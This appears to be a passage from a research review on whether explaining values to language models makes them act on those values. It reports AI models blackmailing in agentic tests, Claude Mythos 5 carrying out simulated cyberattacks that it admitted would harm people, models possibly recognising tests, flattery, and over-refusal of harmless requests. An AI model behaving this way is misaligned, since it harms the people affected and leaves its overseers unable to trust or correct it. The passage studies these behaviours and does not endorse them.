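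The stories showed an AI character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the character set boundaries or coped calmly with criticism, and none was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

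Later training could have erased these gains. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three kept their lead, and their behaviour continued to improve. That is encouraging, but this reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of behaviour that the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

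The researchers list other limits. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies might get different results with their own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, but those tests cover only some of the ways a model could do harm. The researchers also don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations.

### Knowing the traits without showing them

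Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to repeat this success with Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how the team wrote a short document of traits it wanted Gemini to have, trained the model on generated documents about a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed them. The conversations were requests for difficult advice, but the tests covered quite different situations. In one, the model played a therapist whose simulated client tried to get it to confirm his delusions.

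The conversations improved results on all the safety tests, and the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations. But the team spent many weeks working on the documents without any benefit, and often damaged the model's other abilities. The team's early models could list the desired values when asked, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Results were better when each document made clear what Gemini did, how this showed the trait and why. The most successful trait document also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. The team suspects this explanation helped, but it changed several things at once and didn't test them separately.

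Google DeepMind also found that models pick up unintended habits. In an early attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, the team wrote conversations in which asking was reasonable. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" In a later dataset, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. When the team removed those answers and retrained the model, the share of its replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, while its score on the delusion test hardly changed. A model trained on wise advice may therefore learn the wisdom, the adviser's mannerisms, or both.

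### Compassion that faded

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested how long the effect of training on documents lasts. They chose compassion for animals because other safety training rarely addresses it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded each copy's responses to 26 new questions about animals, in settings such as farming and city planning.

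The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the lead disappeared because the first copy's score fell. The rest disappeared as the second copy's score rose, perhaps because the extra training made it better at answering questions in general.

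Differences in training may explain why this result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the effect of documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues used far more text and followed it with training that supported the same values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training. They trained their model on the documents after it had learned to act as an assistant, whereas earlier researchers who found lasting effects started with models that had not had assistant training.

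The study also provides little evidence about teaching with reasons, because its documents deliberately contained no moral arguments. They repeatedly associated concern for animals with good results, such as efficiency and innovation, and attributed this link to respected institutions. One template stated that research at Berkeley had shown that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures. Such appeals to authority were especially effective. The copy trained on documents also received about 5.1 million tokens on the subject, compared with 0.19 million for the other copy. Its early lead of 77% to 40% may therefore be due to repetition and prestige rather than reasons.

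### When good and bad examples did equally well

OpenAI reported the least encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The paper followed up Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that models behave better after training on text about well-behaved AI systems and worse after training on text about badly behaved ones. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chose the right action, and another on 230,000 in which it chose the wrong one. Both sets included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. A third copy was trained on neither set. OpenAI then gave all three copies reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

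On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AI systems and the copy trained on documents about bad ones scored about the same on most tests, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about bad systems scored higher than the one trained on documents about good systems. When the copies acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

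OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, part of the gain in other experiments may come from training on many texts about ethical dilemmas rather than from any particular lesson about them. Another possibility OpenAI raises is that such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested.

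This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' findings than it may seem to. In their experiments, combining documents and demonstrations had a much larger effect than using either alone, and OpenAI used no demonstrations of safe behaviour. OpenAI's documents were also stories about various AI systems making choices, rather than discussions of what this model should value. OpenAI's result conflicts more directly with the claim that documents alone will give a model a better character. Kutasov and colleagues reported large gains from documents followed only by general training, but the two companies used different documents, models and later training, so one can't tell which difference explains the different results.

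### Reasons, better data or more variety

Anthropic's researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both works best. Their experiments support this as practical advice, but it is less clear whether the principles work because they are reasons.

Some of the improvement comes from something other than reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to training conversations about harmful requests. These additions contained no new ethical reasoning, yet the models improved faster on the agentic tests. They also report that misalignment fell further when they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training. This effect doesn't require any change to the reasons in the answers.

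Better writing is another possible explanation. Most of the effect of the conversations in which Claude gave advice came from one step, in which Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. The misalignment rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. But rewriting can also make an answer more careful, accurate and tactful, and the experiment did not separate these changes from better reasoning. Nor did it isolate the effect of careful thought in the added instruction that cut misalignment from 15% to 3%, since that instruction also asked for transparency and deference to people.

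The strongest evidence for training on reasons comes from Li and colleagues, because they controlled for more of the alternatives. In the cheese experiment, both models saw identical demonstrations, so only the explanation could have made them differ. The documents also had to link the preferences to the values explicitly to have this effect. When Li and colleagues kept the rules and the amount of text the same, explanations did more than subrules to stop models from twisting the rules.

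A stricter experiment would compare good reasons with bad ones. Researchers could train one model on refusals with sound explanations, and another on the same refusals with equally long and polished explanations that don't support them. For a refusal to blackmail an engineer, the sound explanation might be that he has a right not to be threatened, and the unsound one that blackmail letters tend to be badly formatted. If both models behaved equally well afterwards, the gain would come from including an explanation that sounds thoughtful, whether or not it is sound. If the model trained on sound reasons behaved better, it would be much harder to attribute the gain to style or length.

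It would also help to have people write some of the explanations. In all these studies, language models wrote the training text and often graded the results too. A model that has learned to write like Claude or Gemini may score higher with a grader from the same family for reasons unrelated to ethics.

### Whether learning from reasons is still imitation

The training procedure is imitation, whether the model trains on essays or on an assistant's explanations. The procedure never tests whether the model finds their arguments convincing.

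A model may still learn more than what is in the text it imitates. The cheese conversations never mentioned art or fashion, but a model that had been trained on text about affordability applied that value to both. People also pick up many reasons by hearing others repeat them, as the guests in Leo's circle did, and they may still use those reasons properly later.

Using a reason properly also means dropping the conclusion when the reason no longer holds, as with the leaking coffee machine. Researchers could easily test the cheese model for this by telling it that Brie now costs less than cream cheese and is sold everywhere. If the model prefers cream cheese because it is affordable, it should switch to Brie. If it kept praising cream cheese for its low price, it would have learned the preference and the stated reason without making one depend on the other.

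Anthropic wouldn't want Claude to pass this test on every subject. The constitution explains at length why Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight, but Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect oversight even if it becomes confident that the explanation is wrong. This is sensible, because a clever user might talk a model out of a sound principle, or flawed training might have distorted its judgement. So in the area where safety matters most, they offer reasons but also ask for behaviour that doesn't depend on Claude accepting them. They admit that this is uncomfortable, and that if Claude doesn't really agree, they may create the gap between values and action that they hoped to avoid.

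The experiments also provide no evidence that models can tell which reasons deserve acceptance. Documents about thrift produced a thrifty model as easily as documents about America produced a patriotic one. In the animal study, a claim about research at Berkeley took the place of an argument. These results fit the view that an explanation is evidence of what the trainer wants, which a defender of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) could accept. The Meaning Alignment Institute needs explanations to be more than that, because it holds that a hearer can assess a reason and reject it. A model that adopted every value anyone explained to it would very easily learn bad values as well as good ones.

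Li and colleagues give the model arguments first and practice afterwards. Aristotle, who put habit before argument, would have questioned this order. It works in at least one respect, because the explanation determines what the model learns from the practice. But early on, Gemini could name its values without showing them in its behaviour, as Aristotle would have predicted of teaching by argument alone.

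Claude shows a similar split. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and even when the researchers added high-quality conversations that followed the constitution. The models had learned a good deal about the values of a character called Claude, but they did not always answer as that character.

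## Whether an AI's stated reasons govern what it does

An AI system might know exactly what people mean by "good" and "cruel", argue well about both, and ignore them when it acts.

If so, giving a machine reasons could teach it what people value without making it safe. Some people know what others value and are indifferent to it. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand trust, kindness and guilt better than most of us, because he makes his living by exploiting them.

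This objection applies less to learning from behaviour, because training on demonstrations directly changes what a model does. But a model trained this way could also learn what people do and approve of, then use that knowledge for other purposes in cases its trainers never tried. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) avoids this problem by defining the robot's goal as maximising the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first, but developers of language models have no guarantee that their models will have that goal.

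### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

Philosophers have long argued about motivational internalism. As Bromwich (2013) states it, this is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something will necessarily be motivated to do it. The motivation may be slight, and other motives may outweigh it. On this view, Tom could judge that he ought to apologise to Leo and put it off out of pride, but he would still have some motivation to apologise.

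Externalists think that moral judgements usually motivate people but don't have to. They cite psychopaths and people with depression, who seem able to judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. They also cite the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as apparently rational and strong-willed but "utterly indifferent" to the moral judgements he seems to make. Milevski's *The challenge of amoralism* defends internalism against such cases. Internalists commonly reply that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements, and that when he says lying is wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong.

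Suppose a model argues convincingly that blackmail is wrong, but this makes no difference to whether it blackmails anyone. For an internalist, the model has only described what people think, as an anthropologist might describe the taboos of another society, and hasn't itself judged that blackmail is wrong. An externalist can accept that the model has correctly judged blackmail to be wrong. But then correct judgement doesn't by itself prevent blackmail, and developers must supply the motivation separately, for instance by rewarding good conduct.

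Some philosophers take a middle view, on which a person can be an amoralist only in a community where moral judgements usually motivate people. This view fits language models fairly well, because they learned the word "wrong" from people who mostly try to avoid what they call wrong. The word could therefore have its ordinary meaning in a model's answers even if the model had no tendency to act on it.

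Whichever view is right, developers need to know whether a model is less likely to do what it calls wrong. A model that blackmailed people slightly less often because it judged blackmail wrong would meet internalism's standard, but developers need the judgement to prevail over the model's other goals. Most tests of moral competence cannot show whether it does, because they mainly check whether models' judgements match people's, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*.

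### Stated values and actual advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models state with the advice they give. They collected 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance and no value is named. For each scenario, a model stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. The model also wrote two replies to the person, one immediately and one after four steps of written reasoning. Two other language models then identified which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

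The researchers scored encouragement as 1, neutrality as 0 and discouragement as −1, and measured the distance between statement and reply as

D = (|v₁ − a₁| + |v₂ − a₂| + … + |v₁₀ − a₁₀|) / 20

v is the score a value gets in the model's statement, and a is its score in the reply. The distance is 0 if they match completely and 1 if they are opposite on every value. Suppose Leo asks whether to quit his job to write. The model states that advice to him should encourage security, achievement and self-direction, and is neutral about the rest. Its reply encourages him to protect his savings, warns him against going his own way and doesn't mention achievement. The differences are 0 for security, 2 for self-direction and 1 for achievement, so the distance is 3/20, or 0.15. The average distance for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 0.17 when it replied immediately and 0.18 when it reasoned first.

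Rakshit and colleagues' main measure is an agreement score that averages how well statement and reply match across the three labels, where 1 is a perfect match. They calculated it for four models on the same 500 scenarios.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
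| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. The changes are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation", in which a model appears to reason from principles but doesn't act on them. Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply.

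Dropping a value isn't always a failure. A good adviser might consider Leo's reputation, decide it matters less than his rent, and leave it out of her answer. The scoring counts an unmentioned value as neutral, so a short reply can count as disagreeing with a statement that endorsed several values even if it contradicts none of them.

The agreement score can also be misleading for values that a model nearly always endorses. GPT-4o scored close to chance on benevolence, one of the values it endorsed most. But if a model endorsed benevolence in all 100 scenarios and its replies promoted it in 90, its score could still be as low as 0.32, because the other two labels would have no correct uses and count as zero. The scores are therefore better for comparing replies with and without reasoning than for judging how large the value-action gap is.

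Rakshit and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with a system that compares the values in a text with the model's stated values and has a language model rewrite the text to match the stated ones. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.45 to 0.58 when applied to the final reply, but only from 0.43 to 0.44 when applied to the reasoning alone. The same automatic scorer guided the rewriting and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the text to that scorer.

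People who compared the replies without knowing which was which found a smaller difference between the methods. Leaving out ties, they thought the corrected reply fitted the stated values better 65–68% of the time when the system had rewritten the reply, 57–60% when it had rewritten the reasoning, and 71–72% when it had rewritten both. This supports checking what a model produces as well as how it reasons. It doesn't show that the model has come to act on its values, because a reply can be corrected without changing the model that wrote it.

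### High principles and the choices that go with them

Moral dilemmas let researchers compare a model's reasons with its choice in a single answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. They collected more than 600 responses and had language models sort the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest in the lowest two stages, social expectations and rules in the middle two, and abstract principles in the highest two.

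About 86% of the responses fell into the highest two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people. Reasons and choices were strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of a lower stage. The gap between reasons and choices was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without making them reason that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

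Kohlberg's stages are a poor tool for finding a gap between a model's stated reasons and its choices. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and someone at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. A person who tells Heinz to obey the law may be thinking of the police or of a principle about what citizens owe one another. Since choices have no stage, a high-stage reason may be consistent with a supposedly low-stage choice. Nor is it suspicious that models cite principles in all six dilemmas, since a moral philosopher probably would too.

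The AI judges are another weakness. Three judges gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they may still have disagreed about individual answers. The judges also had much the same training as the models they judged, so they may all favour principled language. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what this training rewards, and recommend checking the results against human judges.

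Even the strong association doesn't show that the reasons produced the choices. The reasons would also fit the choices if the model, like Haidt's lawyer, chose first and then found a reason.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the choice changes

A model's explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents what led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found it in two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. To find out how much written reasoning affects a choice, researchers have to change the reasoning and see how the choice changes.

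*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, in a nine-by-nine grid maze. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task involved no moral values, but the researchers always knew which moves were best.

They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

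R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here s is the model's position, a is the move it made, and a′ is any move it could have made. T(s, a) is where move a leads from s, g is the inferred value of being there, and E averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. If moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and the model moves left, which has an expected value of 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

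Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so here it brought the model's actions closer to its apparent beliefs and values. These figures are rough because, in positions not used for fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25% right. The researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

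Okcu and colleagues then took the reasoning from one decision, placed it after the prompt for another, and had the model choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made in that position. The written reasoning therefore affected the choice. But the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could identify the point at which the model stated its decision, the preference had usually settled hundreds of words or parts of words earlier. The early reasoning might therefore shape the choice, while much of what follows defends a choice already made.

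### Whether newer models do better

By late 2026, most of the models in these studies were old, small or both. The newer and larger ones often did better. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose agreement with its stated values rose with reasoning, and the two large reasoning models had the narrowest gaps in the dilemmas.

Greater ability hasn't closed the gap between what models say and what they do, however, and better reasoning may also help a model find excuses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often carried out a cyberattack in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model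 was also more likely than less capable Claude models to reason its way towards conclusions that let it continue.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. If they behaved well only because they recognised it, the test can't show how they would behave elsewhere.

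### Training words and conduct to agree

Developers usually train a model's descriptions of itself separately from its behaviour, so the two need not match. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. The model said it wouldn't respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but it wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one.

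The researchers ask a model how it handles a certain kind of request and give it a request of that kind in a separate conversation. The same model then acts as a jury, judging from several ethical outlooks whether the reply follows the stated rule. Reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the rule and the reply. The researchers can use this reward to change the model's descriptions, its behaviour or both.

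Training that changed Llama's descriptions made them much more accurate. Gemini read each description and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the description was true. Llama refused 36% of these before the training and 92% after. Training that changed Llama's behaviour instead of its descriptions made it safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 15% of the time before this training and 0.5% after. But Llama also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, and its descriptions didn't become a better guide to borderline cases. Gemini predicted Llama's responses in those cases less accurately with the descriptions than without.

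It matters whether a model becomes consistent by changing its behaviour or its description of that behaviour. A model that sometimes writes discriminatory essays can become consistent by admitting it, which helps an auditor but leaves the essays just as harmful. Consistency can also be trivial. During development, models often gave "be safe" as their rule for everything, and a model that said it would refuse every request and then did so would also be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific rules and penalised needless refusals. They found similar gains in Qwen3-8B, but it refused so little that its training gave it few chances to learn where its rules should apply. They didn't test whether the descriptions stay accurate when people deliberately try to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

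An accurate description of behaviour also needn't include a reason for it. For example, "I refuse any request with the word 'bomb' in it" might be true of a model without explaining what is wrong with bombs.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, come closer to asking a model for the reason it acts on. They train it to say whether its answer would change without one part of the prompt. In one task, that part is a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. In another, the model judges someone's conduct in a Reddit post, and the part is an instruction that presents the story as the user's own or as somebody else's. If Tom describes the dinner as his own story, a flattering model may excuse him when it would have blamed a stranger. An accurate prediction of its verdict without the instruction would show whether it excused him for what he did or because he was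 the one asking.

The researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed such cues, and trained the model to report those changes. They also trained it to keep answering the original questions as before, but its behaviour still drifted, so some of the explanations it was learning became outdated. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that matched its new behaviour, rather than the outdated one, in 79% of cases with hints and 82% with Reddit posts. In a third task, about whether its refusals depended on who the user claimed to be, the figure was 63%.

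Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they found signs of it inside the model. In the task with hints, they altered the model's internal activity and found that the effects on its answers correlated closely with the effects on its explanations (0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in a model they had trained without restraining its behaviour, and that model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new one. This suggests that the coupled model used some of the same processing to answer a question and to explain its answer.

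Coupling depends on the training explanations staying reasonably close to what the model currently does. When the researchers varied the share of explanations that were correct for the model's current behaviour, coupling appeared at about 70% or more and disappeared at 60%. An experiment that varied the speed of training suggested that other factors matter too. Coupling also appeared when the researchers combined the explanation training with other training that changed the model's behaviour, such as training on warm, sympathetic replies of a kind known to make models more flattering. Developers might therefore be able to detect such side effects by asking the model, without preparing new explanations each time.

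So far, Guo and colleagues have trained each model on one narrow task, in which they already knew which cue to ask about. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way can report an influence its developers hadn't thought of. When a model correctly reports that it went easy on Tom because he was the one asking, Ruth knows what to object to, although the model has still gone easy on him.
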